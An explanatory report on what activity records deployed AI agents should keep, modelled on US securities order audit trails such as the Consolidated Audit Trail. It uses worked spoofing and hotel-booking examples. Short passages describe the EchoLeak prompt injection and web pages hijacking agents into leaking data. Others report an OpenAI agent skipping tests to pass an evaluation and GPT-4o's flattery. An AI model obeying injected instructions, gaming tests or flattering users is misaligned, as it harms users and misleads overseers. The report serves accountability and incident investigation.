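# What activity records deployed AI agents should keep for external verification

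## Order audit trails, AI agents and why they are compared

An order audit trail is a time-ordered record of what happened to each instruction to buy or sell a security, from when it was given until it led to a trade or lapsed. American regulators have required such records in some form since 1996. Their largest system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), follows every order in US stocks and listed options across all markets.

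AI agents present a related problem. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by acting through other systems, often over many steps. Agents now buy, write, send and change things for people, and when something goes wrong, outsiders often have only the operator's account of what the agent did. Several writers have looked to financial markets for a remedy, because markets also shifted from human to automated decisions, and their regulators had to decide what evidence to require.

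### Orders, trades and the people who police them

An order is an instruction to trade, such as to buy 500 shares of a company at no more than $20 each. An investor usually gives it to a broker, who sends it on the investor's behalf to an exchange, such as Nasdaq, or to one of the private venues that compete with exchanges. A trade happens only when the order is matched with another on compatible terms, and many orders are never matched. The investor may cancel the order or change its price, and the broker may split it between exchanges.

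The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees these markets. Self-regulatory organizations (SROs) do much of the daily policing, and must enforce the law and their own rules against their members. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) lists 26 exchanges and one association, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), as SROs. A broker active on several exchanges therefore answers to several SROs, and no exchange can tell from its own systems what that broker did elsewhere.

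Trade records leave out much of what traders do. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares for more than the market is paying. She enters orders to buy 50,000 shares just below the current price, with no intention of buying any. Other traders, many of them automated, mistake this for real demand and raise their bids. She sells her 1,000 shares at the better price and cancels the buy orders. This is called spoofing, and it is illegal. The trade record contains only an ordinary sale, while the order record also contains the buy orders and their cancellation. According to the SEC, investigators use CAT data to look for this kind of manipulation because the older system of trade reports doesn't include orders, routes, changes or cancellations.

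### From blue sheets to the Consolidated Audit Trail

For several decades brokers answered regulators' questions on printed forms called blue sheets, after the color of the paper. As trading grew in the late 1980s, the SEC and the SROs replaced these with electronic blue sheets (EBS), which remain in use. When a regulator requests data, the broker sends the security, date, amount and price of each trade in a standard format, along with the customer's name, address and tax number if the trade was for a customer. EBS data cover only executed trades, and a regulator needs some idea of what to ask for, and whom to ask, before it can get any data.

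Routine collection of order-level data grew out of an enforcement case. In 1996 a settlement with the SEC required the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's forerunner, to build an accurate, time-sequenced record of orders and trades in Nasdaq stocks, which became the Order Audit Trail System (OATS). A similar settlement in 2000 required a group of options exchanges to build a trail for options. OATS later expanded to cover all exchange-listed stocks, and FINRA supplemented it with data from other exchanges, but nobody had a complete view across markets. To follow one order, investigators had to merge sources that used different formats and sometimes had no identifier in common, which the SEC describes as slow and prone to error.

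At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a sell order for 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, set off a chain of rapid buying and selling, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 9% in roughly ten minutes (IT Brew, 2025). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) puts the crash's temporary losses at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, with trading volume almost eight times that of the same period the day before. The official account took a few months to appear. The trade press has since treated that delay as the origin of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). WatersTechnology's *CAT Needed Now More Than Ever* says regulators had "struggled to grasp what had happened".

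The crash gave the CAT project urgency, but SEC staff had very probably begun drafting the rule behind it earlier, since the SEC proposed that rule on May 26, 2010, only twenty days after the crash. Even if the CAT had existed at the time, it would not have held all the evidence. The contracts in that large sell order were stock-index futures, which fall under a different regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and are not covered by the CAT.

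People also still disagree about the cause. An explainer from the London School of Economics blames a selling algorithm that ignored market conditions, and the reactions of high-frequency traders. Later research cited in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* found that the high-frequency algorithms made the fall worse but didn't start it. Prosecutors pursued a lone day trader, Navinder Sarao, for spoofing, though WatersTechnology considers it far-fetched that he brought the market down by himself. A good record of orders can establish the sequence of events, but people still disagree about which event mattered most. Agent records may likewise not be enough to assign blame automatically.

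In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the SROs to jointly design and run a single audit trail. According to FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail*, the trail must identify every order in stocks and listed options on any US market, along with any change, cancellation or resulting trade. Brokers and exchanges both report to a database, whose operator joins their reports into one history for each order. The SEC approved the SROs' plan in 2016. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body, states in *Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT)* that the transaction database was fully working by December 2021. FINRA had switched off OATS that September. On July 15, 2024, fourteen years after the crash and twelve after the rule, the SROs told the SEC that the CAT was complete. The system has cost far more than the SEC forecast, and in April 2026 the agency opened a review of the whole arrangement.

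### AI agents and the parties around them

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency when it acts more directly in the world, pursues longer-term goals, and receives less human intervention or instruction on how to proceed. An image classifier has hardly any agency, while a language model that can search for flights, pay for one and email the itinerary has a fair amount.

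Such an agent works through tool calls, each of which is a single request to another program or service. To book a trip, the agent might send one request to read the user's calendar, another to an airline's site for prices, a third to pay, and a fourth to send the email. Between calls, the model receives the results and generates text that leads to the next step, but only the calls can change anything outside the agent.

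Several parties are involved in an agent's activity. The developer builds the model or the agent. The deployer, which may be the same company, runs the agent and offers it to users. The user gives the instructions. The service is the outside system the agent acts on, in this case the airline. Each party sees a different part of what happens. As Chan and colleagues point out, a deployer generally has access to all of the agent's inputs and outputs, whereas the airline receives only the requests sent to it.

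It is hard to measure how much agents do unattended, but they clearly do work that involves money. IDC (2026), a market research firm, cites an industry survey in which more than a third of organizations had put agents into finance and accounting, while most said they could not verify what their agents do across business systems. Figures like these often come from firms that sell advice or software, so the exact shares deserve some caution. Individuals use agents too. Bloomberg's *The Messy, Booming, Unproven World of AI-Powered Day Trading* (2026) describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania who trained an agent on his own trading instincts because trading options around a day job had worn him out. In May 2026 the broker Robinhood began offering accounts for agents, with separate funds and a pause control.

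### What external verification adds to monitoring

External verification means checking a claim about an agent against evidence, without having to trust the agent's developer or deployer. The claim might be that the agent sent only the message its user had approved, or that it never opened a certain file. The verifier could be a regulator, a court, an insurer, or a customer with a complaint.

Companies already monitor their own agents, but they do it to catch trouble as it happens, not to provide records for external verification. The trading firm Knight Capital shows what can happen without monitoring. On August 1, 2012, a botched software release caused Knight's order router to flood the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. *Useful Is Not Governable*, an essay on AI agents by meelod, emphasizes that automated emails had reported an error before the market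 opened and nobody treated them as a warning. A perfect audit trail would not have saved Knight, but it would have let other people establish afterwards what the router had done.

A company can also monitor well without keeping any records to show an outsider. Chan and colleagues compare real-time monitoring to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message at once without storing any conversation. Some cloud providers similarly sell language models with automatic abuse checks and no logs. Customers with trade secrets have good reason to want this, but nobody can later reconstruct an incident from a filter that stores nothing.

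Where logs do exist, they mostly stay inside the company. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public notices outline the attack but omit the logs that outsiders would need to work out why the agent complied or judge whether the fix was good enough. Ezell and colleagues add that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Public databases of AI incidents do not supply the missing information, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions.

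To get evidence out of firms in a form others could use, securities regulators had to decide what firms must record, who may see it, and how to protect the people in the records. The required record grew from completed trades to every step in the life of an order. Access has stayed narrow, with SEC and SRO staff allowed to query the CAT for regulatory purposes and the public excluded. The 2016 plan provided for names, addresses and tax numbers in the central system, but the SEC has since dropped that requirement through a series of exemptions and a January 2026 amendment. The CAT now tracks each customer by a code, and a regulator who wants the name must ask the broker.

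All three questions also apply to agents. The one about people is probably harder, because an agent's log may contain the contents of a mailbox, while an order reveals only that somebody wanted some shares. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over a wide range of activities, information about agents may amount to information about their users, and that governments or deployers could misuse it for surveillance.

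### Who has drawn the comparison

Comparisons between AI agents and automated trading usually start with the 2010 flash crash. Chan and colleagues cite it as a case of automated systems caught in a destabilizing feedback loop, and they suggest that agents that trade should be monitored at least as strictly as human traders. They also note that the CFTC collects identifying details on traders above a certain size so that it can add up one person's dealings across brokers. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect personal assistants to bargain with each other at speeds like those of high-frequency trading. They go further than Chan and colleagues by proposing layers of oversight: automated overseers that flag trouble, automated holds on suspect transactions, and human experts for the hardest cases. They argue that this system depends on tamper-proof ledgers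 and on standardized audit trails that investigators can use to find root causes.

*The Blueprint Already Exists*, an essay by ssavitt, gives the most detailed mapping, pairing four pieces of market regulation with counterparts for agents. A broker's duty to document why it chose a trading venue becomes a record of the information an agent had when it acted. The rule on unalterable storage carries over almost unchanged. The clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller, becomes a check that blocks any action without a valid authorization on file, and market surveillance becomes monitoring for unusual agent behavior. The essay does not cover the CAT or OATS, so using the order audit trail in particular as a pattern for agent records is an inference from this literature.

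It is reasonable to compare AI agents' activity records with order audit trails. A user instructs an agent, which sends tool calls to services, much as a customer instructs a broker, who sends orders to exchanges. In both cases, the steps happen too fast for a person to approve each one, they pass through several firms, and someone may have to reconstruct them later from those firms' records.

### Where the comparison fails

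ssavitt calls the match between the two problems exact. It isn't, and the differences matter for almost every design choice.

Orders for any security share a common format. Each has a side, a quantity and usually a price, and only a handful of things can happen to it. An agent may send a refund, rewrite a program or delete a folder, and no short list of fields fits all of these. According to meelod, a position limit has a clear meaning in trading, but its equivalent for an agent depends on the setting. There is also no agreed format for agent records. An individual draft on agent audit trails, submitted to the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body) in March 2026, proposes a standard for how agents should log their activities, citing the lack of one as the reason.

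The firms that report to the CAT are licensed and belong to an SRO that can inspect them, and a broker that fails to report puts its business at risk. Nobody needs a license to run an agent. Chan and colleagues note that users can download a model and run it on their own hardware, or combine parts from several providers, leaving no separate deployer to keep a log. Even when a company runs the agent, it may be hard to tell who or what made a decision. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey, observes that market rules assume identifiable traders and systems that firms change only through a formal process. Agent systems often spread one decision over several components, and an update to the underlying model can change their behavior.

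Order audit trails rest on Section 17 of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires exchanges and brokers to make and keep the records that the SEC prescribes, and to provide copies. No equivalent duty to an authority with that kind of reach exists for AI agents in general. This may be the most serious gap, because firms did not build any of the order trails unprompted. The trails of 1996 and 2000 came out of enforcement cases, and the CAT came out of a federal rule.

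Some of these objections are weaker within finance. If an agent sends an order through an American broker, the CAT records it like any other order. But the record begins with the order, so it leaves out the user's instructions to the agent and the web page the agent had just read. An order audit trail also leaves out decisions not to trade. The best decision Nesler's agent made in its first week was to stay out of a surge in Nvidia's share price, which spared him an estimated $10,000 loss. Preventive controls have a similar gap. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) finds that the controls missing from academic designs for trading agents are already mandatory for algorithmic trading but have not yet been mapped to agents.

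Harm is also easier to notice in a market, where prices move and losses appear in dollars within minutes. meelod considers this the best argument against using finance as a model, since a biased hiring screen or a bad decision on someone's benefits may do damage slowly and without setting off an alarm. This is a fair objection to circuit breakers and other devices that need a number to trigger them, but a weaker objection to keeping records. If nobody notices the harm for months, investigators will depend even more on what the agent's operator recorded at the time.

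## Which agent actions to record and in what detail

A recording rule must specify which events produce a record and what each record contains. The CAT's rules specify both for orders. They would need adapting for agents, but firms have worked with them for years, and the firms' arguments with the SEC over what to leave out are on file.

### The life of an order in the CAT

According to the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*, brokers and exchanges must report an order's origination (or first receipt from a customer), routing to another firm, receipt by that firm, modification, cancellation and execution. They must do the same for quotes, which are standing offers to buy or sell at a stated price.

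An order report also includes the order's "material terms", which are the security, the price, the size, whether it is to buy or sell, the order type, how long it stays valid, and any special handling instructions. Size has a displayed and a hidden part, because a trader may show the market 500 shares and hold back another 4,500. Sell orders are marked if they are short sales, and option orders include the strike price. Each of these terms affects what the order does in the market or which rules apply to it. This suggests that a detail of an agent's action is material if a different value would have changed the action's effect or whether the agent had permission to take it.

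Firms that report to the CAT want to report less. SIFMA told the SEC that the technical specifications are "unnecessarily large and complex" and should cover only essential transactions, errors and data elements. The SEC asked in April 2026 which events the CAT should capture and in how much detail, and mentioned rejected orders, which are not among the stages above. A November 2026 proposal would put the SEC in charge of the whole system, but exchanges and brokers would still report "substantially the same trade data", according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public can comment until January 25, 2027.

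### A spoofed sale in numbers

The spoofing trader from the previous section has 1,000 shares to sell. Suppose the best bid is $20.00 and she wants $20.05.

| Time | Event | In blue-sheet data | In CAT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | She offers 1,000 shares at $20.05 | No | Yes |
| 10:00:02 | She enters five orders to buy 10,000 shares each at $19.99 | No | Yes |
| 10:00:04 | Other traders raise their bids from $20.00 to $20.05 | No | Yes |
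| 10:00:04 | She sells 1,000 shares at $20.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 10:00:05 | She cancels all five buy orders | No | Yes |

She makes an extra $50 (1,000 times five cents). Everything in her blue-sheet entry is true, and adding more fields to it wouldn't expose the scheme, because the evidence is in events that have no entry.

An investigator can recognize spoofing when a trader places large orders on one side of the market, makes a small sale on the other, cancels the large orders within moments of the sale, and repeats the sequence twenty minutes later. The cancellations alone prove little, since honest traders routinely cancel orders. The investigator therefore needs a record of all the events, in order.

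### Attempts, refusals and reversals

We can infer fairly directly that a log of an agent's completed actions would have the same gap as the blue sheets. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a public folder and deletes the copy ten minutes later. Anyone who compares the files before and after will find no difference, but a stranger may have downloaded the list in between. Or suppose an agent tries forty times to open the payroll file and fails every time. Its owner would want to know about the attempts even though they changed nothing.

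Ezell and colleagues point out that formal reporting systems in aviation and healthcare collect near-misses as well as accidents. They also adopt the OECD's distinction between an AI incident, which leads to harm, and an AI hazard, which could plausibly have led to harm. A refused action is often a hazard in this sense, and investigators can't learn from it if the log omits refusals.

Failed actions also matter because they can explain a bad result. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. The order system limits how many requests it will answer, so the lookup sometimes fails, and the agent then gives generic advice. Without a record of the failed lookup, an investigator could easily blame the model for a problem in the order system.

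An agent log should have one record for each request and another for its result, because some requests get no answer. If the log gets an entry only when a call returns, it will have no trace of a call that never returned. For example, an agent that sends a payment and gets no reply doesn't know whether the money has moved, and if it tries again the customer may pay twice. An order trail already records orders and their executions as separate events, so an order that is never executed is still in the data.

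Agents also read things, and the CAT is no model for recording this because it doesn't cover what traders look at. Reading can itself be harmful, as when an agent opens a medical file it has no legitimate reason to see. It can also lead to harm. In one example from Ezell and colleagues, malicious text on a web page hijacks an agent, which then sends a user's private information to a third party. If the log started when the agent sent the information, it would not include the page that caused the leak.

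An event list for agents would start with the instruction and include every request to read or change something. It would also include any delegation to another agent, that agent's receipt of the task, permission or refusal, the result if there is one, and any later cancellation or reversal.

### A hotel booking in ten records

Suppose a traveler asks her assistant, Company A's Agent A, to book a room in Vienna for two nights and spend at most €400 in total. Agent A delegates the job to Agent B, which belongs to Company B. Agent B holds three rooms, releases two, has one payment refused and then pays €620 for the whole stay.

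| Row | Time | From and to | Action | Result | What nobody could establish without this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:00 | Traveler to Agent A | Book two nights in Vienna, at most €400 in total | Accepted | That she set a limit, and for what |
| 2 | 09:00:05 | Agent A to Agent B | Book two nights in Vienna, "max €400" | Accepted | That the words "in total" were lost here |
| 3 | 09:00:11 | Agent B to Hotel 1 | Hold a room at €380 | Held | That a room within the limit was available |
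| 4 | 09:00:12 | Agent B to Hotel 2 | Hold a room at €396 | Held | That there was a second such room |
| 5 | 09:00:12 | Agent B to Hotel 3 | Hold a room at €620 | Held | That Agent B was considering this room before any payment failed |
| 6 | 09:00:20 | Agent B to payment service | Pay Hotel 1 €380 | Refused | That Agent B tried to buy the cheapest room |
| 7 | 09:00:24 | Agent B to Hotel 1 | Release the room | Released | That Hotel 1 could sell its room again |
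| 8 | 09:00:25 | Agent B to Hotel 2 | Release the room | Released | That Agent B gave up an affordable room before paying for a dearer one |
| 9 | 09:00:31 | Agent B to payment service | Pay Hotel 3 €620 | Paid | Who made the charge, and when |
| 10 | 09:00:33 | Agent B to Agent A | "Room booked" | Received | What Company A knew while it could still cancel |

A rule that covered only completed purchases would preserve only row 9, which makes it look as if Agent B ignored the budget. With row 2, it is also possible that Agent B took €400 as the limit per night, in which case €620 for two nights, or €310 a night, was within budget. Much of the blame would then belong to Company A, whose agent dropped two words.

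Row 8 makes things look worse for Company B. Its agent was already holding a room for €396, which met the limit on either reading, and released it six seconds before paying for a more expensive one. Perhaps Hotel 3 pays a higher commission, or perhaps Agent B ranked the rooms by guest reviews. The ten rows don't contain the reason, so any evidence of it would have to come from Agent B's instructions or reasoning.

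The hotels also have an interest in these records, because nobody else can book a room while Agent B holds it. An agent that placed thousands of holds a day and released nearly all of them could keep rooms off the market at almost no cost to itself. As with spoofing, the evidence would be in the holds and releases, and a list of paid bookings would not show it.

The table also has no row for the traveler's approval, because nobody asked her whether she would accept a price €220 above her limit. But an outsider can't tell that from the table, since the row would also be missing if somebody had asked her and failed to log it. The payment record should therefore have a field for human approval that must be filled in, even if only with "none".

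### What one record should contain

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), the IETF draft mentioned in the previous section, requires twelve fields in every record and defines more for particular kinds of action. It is still only a proposal, and the August version expires in February 2027. The table below shows the fields derived from the booking, as applied to row 9 (the €620 payment), alongside their nearest equivalents in the draft.

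| Field | Entry for the €620 payment | Nearest equivalent in Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Person served | The traveler, under a code | None |
| Agent and model | Agent B and its version; the model and its version | Agent and version required; model optional |
| Permission relied on | Card details passed on by Company A; limit of "max €400" | Type of credential optional; limits optional, in delegation records only |
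| Tool | The payment service | Name required |
| Target | Hotel 3, with the booking number | No separate field |
| Parameters | €620, two nights | Hash only |
| Time | Sent 09:00:31, answered 09:00:32 | Required, with a note of whether the record came before or after the action |
| Result | Paid, with the payment service's reference number | One of five outcomes, with a hash of the response |
| Human approval | None | Optional field for human intervention; separate records for referrals to a person |

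The agent and the model have separate version fields because a company can replace the model without changing the rest of the software, and the agent may then behave differently. The tool and the target have separate fields because the same payment service can pay any hotel. Permission includes both how the agent got access and what the access was for. A record that contains only "bearer token" (a kind of digital key) covers the first part, but the traveler's complaint is about the second. Approval depends on what the person saw, since someone who clicks "yes" to "Book the hotel?" hasn't agreed to pay €620.

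Sharif requires a "trust level" in every record, which reflects how thoroughly somebody has verified the agent's identity. The most surprising gap in the draft is that it has no set field for the person the agent acted for. A company that runs one agent for 10,000 customers could follow the draft fully and still be unable to pick out one customer's records from the log alone.

Sharif also keeps nearly all content out of the log. Parameters, inputs, outputs and reasoning appear only as hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. Anyone who has the original data can recompute the hash and check that it matches, but the hash alone doesn't reveal the data. An investigator who opened Company B's log would learn that Agent B had called the payment service successfully, but not that the amount was €620. An optional field for estimated cost might hold the figure, but it seems meant for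 the expense of running the agent, because the sub-costs Sharif suggests for it are computing, API calls (requests to other software) and tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to retain activity logs and give them to incident investigators on request, and they count sensitive material such as browser history as useful evidence. Sharif's draft, by contrast, allows companies to keep such data in a separate system linked to the log but doesn't require them to. If Company B deletes the original parameters, the hash is useful only if someone else, such as the payment service, has kept an identical copy.

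One possible compromise is to record amounts, limits and targets in plain form, since they are short and usually determine whether the agent had permission to act. Emails, documents and web pages could stay in a separate store, with a hash in the record, provided that somebody has a duty to keep the store. This would still expose some private information, because the name of a target can be private too. For example, a payment to a clinic reveals something about the patient.

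Reversals are another weak point, because none of Sharif's five outcomes (success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated) fits an action that succeeded and that the agent later undid. Agent B's releases in rows 7 and 8 would appear as two more successful calls to the hotels, and because the parameters are hashed, a reader of the log couldn't tell that they canceled the holds in rows 3 and 4. This would be easy to fix by adding a field where the agent's software records which earlier entry an action reverses.

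The August draft includes nine standard reason codes for refusals, such as a revoked identity or a match on a sanctions list. Exceeding a spending limit isn't one of them, although companies may add their own. The draft also distinguishes between "denied", when a policy or authorization check blocks the action, and "failure", when an error stops it. The refused €380 payment could be either, depending on why the payment service turned it down. The difference would matter to a later investigator because a technical fault might justify trying again, while a refusal by the card issuer probably wouldn't.

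Sharif goes further than the CAT's rules on when the record must exist. The March version, as Sharif first submitted it, had no field for this, so a company that logged everything after the fact could have records that looked just like those of a company whose checks had really stopped something. The August version requires the log entry for a denied or escalated decision to come before any action. For uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the entry must also come first for every payment, every delegation and every change to an outside system. Each of these should have two records, one for the authorization and one for the result.

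However, the wording needs work, because "success" means only that the agent had permission to go ahead if the record was made before the action, but that the action worked if it was made afterwards. A search of the log for successful payments would also return payments that passed a check but then failed.

The draft also has optional fields for the agent's confidence in a decision, the number of alternatives it considered and its own estimate of the risk. These may help a developer with debugging. An outside verifier should give them little weight, because any figures the agent produces itself are part of the conduct under investigation. It would be more useful to know what the agent could have done. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access as a cause of incidents, since an attacker who takes over an agent can use everything the agent can reach. Sharif recommends listing the enabled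 tools in the first record of each session, which would let an investigator check for excessive access.

### How much detail for small actions

A record of everything an agent does would be bulky, and regulators don't require a complete record even for trading orders. The SEC has recently left two kinds of activity out of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), for different reasons.

Some exchanges still have trading floors, where brokers call out orders and market makers (firms that continually offer to buy and sell) call out quotes. In June 2025 the SEC postponed the requirement to report this spoken activity until July 31, 2030. It refused the SROs' request for a permanent exclusion because they hadn't shown that one was necessary or appropriate. The cost estimates in the comments on the plan also covered spoken and manual dealing away from the floor, which is a separate problem. On the floor,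 traders carry handheld devices and much of the information is already in electronic systems. One suggestion was that each floor participant would need a full-time employee just to handle CAT reporting, but the SEC thought that firms could find something cheaper.

The other exclusion concerns requests for quotes, in which a trader asks several firms for a price. Some electronic responses aren't yet firm offers, because the responder has to take a further step before a trade can happen. In January 2026 the SEC exempted these responses from reporting, with no conditions and no end date. This time it did weigh value against cost, and concluded that the information wasn't worth collecting. It added that if a response leads to a trade, the orders that follow will still reach the CAT.

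A regulator of agents could learn from both decisions. For the trading floor, the SEC left it to those who wanted the exclusion to justify it, and expected cost figures for that specific activity rather than a broader category. Under the reasoning about quotes, an agent would not have to keep every draft of an email, provided that the version it sends is on record. That reasoning applies less well to what an agent reads, because a quote that nobody accepts has no further effect, while a web page with hidden instructions can influence everything the agent does afterwards, including actions that seem unrelated to the page.

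An obvious rule is to record higher-stakes actions in more detail. For searches of public information, the record could include only the agent, tool, time and result. Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and access to private data would get the full set of fields. Sharif's requirement to make records before the action follows a similar idea, but it depends on the legal category of the whole system. A hotel-booking agent probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so its €620 payment would fall outside the stricter rule.

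Suppose instead that Company A and Company B keep full records only for actions worth €500 or more. The €620 payment would get a full record, but the refused €380 payment and the delegation in row 2, which involved no payment, would not. The limit changed its meaning in that delegation, and a short record would read "delegated to Agent B, accepted", without the words that caused the trouble. The value of a step when the agent takes it is a poor guide to how much it will matter later, so it would be better to set the level of detail by what the task allows. Once the traveler has authorized an agent to spend her money, every step that passes on her instructions or commits someone to something would get a full record, and only the searches would get short ones.

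Thresholds still miss harm that builds up through small steps. The spoofer in the example made $50, which no sensible threshold would catch, and she could repeat it all day. An agent could make thirty payments of €45 under a €50 threshold and spend €1,350. It could also open customer files one at a time until it had read 5,000 of them, and there would be no amounts of money to add up.

Securities law deals with part of this by counting trades over both a day and a month. A trader must register with the SEC as a "large trader" after trading two million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million worth in a calendar month. Someone who trades 1.5 million shares a day at $10 each never reaches the daily threshold but passes the monthly one on the fourteenth trading day. The totals combine all the accounts a trader controls, at any broker, so a trader can't stay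 under the thresholds by splitting trades among accounts.

Thresholds for agents could likewise apply to daily and monthly totals, and could count files opened or messages sent as well as money. Those totals can only be calculated if every action leaves a record, so records of low-stakes actions can be shorter but can't be left out. Since anyone who knows a threshold can stay below it, a regulator might also require full records for a random sample of small actions. Harm is harder to detect when many agents each cause a small part of it, because someone would first have to combine records from different companies.

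### What activity records have settled so far

Public evidence on this point is limited because companies keep most logs private, but the cases that Ezell and colleagues collect suggest which problems an activity record can settle. They sort the causes of incidents into three groups: how developers built and trained the system, the circumstances in which it worked, and the agent's errors in understanding, deciding or acting. An activity record is best at showing the circumstances and the agent's actions. In a 2024 case, a user gave an agent remote access to his computer, and the agent made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. A list of the commands it ran, with their results, should be enough to work out what broke the machine.

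In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An agent built on the same model could go wrong in the same way. A complete log of Grok's replies would have shown how often this happened, but not why. xAI said that someone had modified the system prompt, the standing instructions that Grok receives with every conversation, to direct a particular response on a political topic. A dated record of changes to the prompt would let an outsider check that statement.

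In the other, harder case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 that made the model excessively flattering. The company knew what it had changed but couldn't be sure of the cause. Its best guess was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to produce the flattery. More detailed records of the model's conversations would have documented the flattery but not explained it. Explaining it required research into how training affects behavior.

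In a 2025 evaluation, an OpenAI agent was supposed to write software that passed a set of tests, but it cheated by skipping them. A log of its actions would include the skipped tests, but they might have looked like an oversight. Researchers found the strategy in the agent's reasoning trace, the text it produced while working.

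## Recording instructions, settings and reasoning without exposing trade secrets

Agent B's reason for giving up the €396 room could be in its standing instructions, its code or its reasoning trace, and companies guard all three. Securities and futures regulators have already fought with trading firms over settings and code, and the outcomes apply fairly well to agents.

### Settings that never appear in the order

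A broker sends orders to an exchange through a port, a connection that the exchange configures for that broker. The two can agree on settings that apply to every order sent through the port. For example, "do not route" stops the exchange from passing an order on to another market, and another setting stops a firm from trading with itself. These settings don't appear in the order message, so the exchange can handle two identical messages differently if they arrive through different ports.

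The CAT's rules treat special handling instructions as material terms of an order, which both the sender and the receiver must report. The SEC concluded that brokers also had to report port-level settings. Brokers replied that they had no records of these settings to report from. The SEC's *Order Granting Exemptive Relief* (2026) acknowledges that the sending firm generally doesn't have the settings in its books, and may change one through a web portal, by email or just by asking.

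The SEC relaxed this reporting requirement in stages. It granted a temporary exemption in December 2020 and extended it in 2022. In November 2023 it exempted brokers from reporting six named settings on exchange ports, provided the exchanges included those settings in their own record of each order, even if the settings had not affected it. In January 2026 it extended the exemption to all port-level settings, including those on ports run by private trading venues and other brokers. The recipient of an order must still report any setting that is a material term.

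The request behind the 2026 order came from the Financial Information Forum, a group of brokers, exchanges and technology vendors. It argued that the CAT already had all this data from the receivers. Two-sided reporting would have forced every pair of connected firms to exchange and translate settings daily, at a cost it called "enormous". It also argued that the extra reports would make the trail worse, because if brokers copied the receiver's settings into their own reports, investigators could no longer distinguish what the sender had known from what the receiver had applied.

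The SEC decided that catching mismatches between the port settings a broker believes it has and the ones the exchange applies wasn't worth the cost. For example, a broker might believe that its port has a price-sliding instruction, which lets the exchange adjust an order's price in certain situations, when the exchange never switched it on. Reports from both the broker and the exchange would reveal the misunderstanding, but the exchange's report alone shows only what the exchange did. In April 2026, however, the SEC asked whether regulators can understand trading accurately if some material terms are missing from the data. Some firms still deny that the rules ever covered port settings.

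### The settings behind an agent

No source applies the port-settings dispute to AI agents, but the two cases are closely similar. Suppose Company B's system prompt contains the line "Prefer hotels that pay at least 15% commission." The line affects every booking Agent B makes but does not appear in its messages to Agent A. Tool permissions also work in the background and determine whether the agent can pay at all. So do policies enforced by the surrounding software, such as a block on payments above €1,000. The model version is a setting too, and the developer may change it without any action by Company B.

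If agent records followed the SEC's solution, whoever applied a setting would have to record it. Company A can't see Company B's system prompt and could only guess at it, so Company B would record which version of each setting was in force at each action. The condition from November 2023 is worth copying too, because a setting that changed nothing can still be evidence. The €1,000 limit didn't block the €620 payment, but an investigator could learn from it that Company B's software would have let Agent B spend more than twice what the traveler allowed.

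Records kept by only one side have the same weakness here as in the CAT. The traveler may believe she told her assistant to ask before paying, while Company A's system has that option switched off. Only a second copy would expose the mismatch. Whenever a setting changes, Company A could email her a dated list of the settings she has chosen. That would be far less work than the brokers faced, because she would have one short list to keep and nothing to report.

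*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) specifies how to check a company's claim that the agent it runs is the one it documented. The record of each run must identify the model, the matching version of the tool definitions, and every control around the agent, such as an approval step. An auditor must be able to compare these with the versions in force. Documenting the model alone is not enough, and Zhao notes that draft documentation guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers only datasets and models, leaving whole systems to later work.

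Settings alone are limited evidence. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a law firm's document agent has permission to email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The configuration shows that the permission was too broad, but it can't establish whether a person approved the emails the agent sent in March, because it doesn't record emails. An investigator needs both the settings and the action records, with a version number in each record to link them.

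### The fight over trading source code

Source code caused a fiercer dispute than port settings. In December 2015 the CFTC, which regulates futures, proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have required automated trading firms to keep a repository of their source code and record who made each material change, when, and why. According to WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015), any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department could have seen the code on request. At the time, the CFTC could obtain code in fewer situations, and firms often negotiated the conditions.

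The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), a revised proposal, summarizes the comments. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the code provisions the most important part of the rule and argued that regulators can't work back from market data to a manipulative algorithm. Many trading firms feared that hackers would steal their code from government servers, and some thought the rule unconstitutional. One commenter wondered whether Microsoft would have to disclose Excel's source code if a trader had built an algorithm in a spreadsheet.

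A more useful objection was that code alone wouldn't explain much. At a public roundtable in June 2016, several participants said that investigators might also need log files to find out whether a market movement, a changed parameter or a piece of the code had triggered a trade. The same applies to agents, probably more strongly, because a prompt that is harmless on most web pages may lead to disaster on one.

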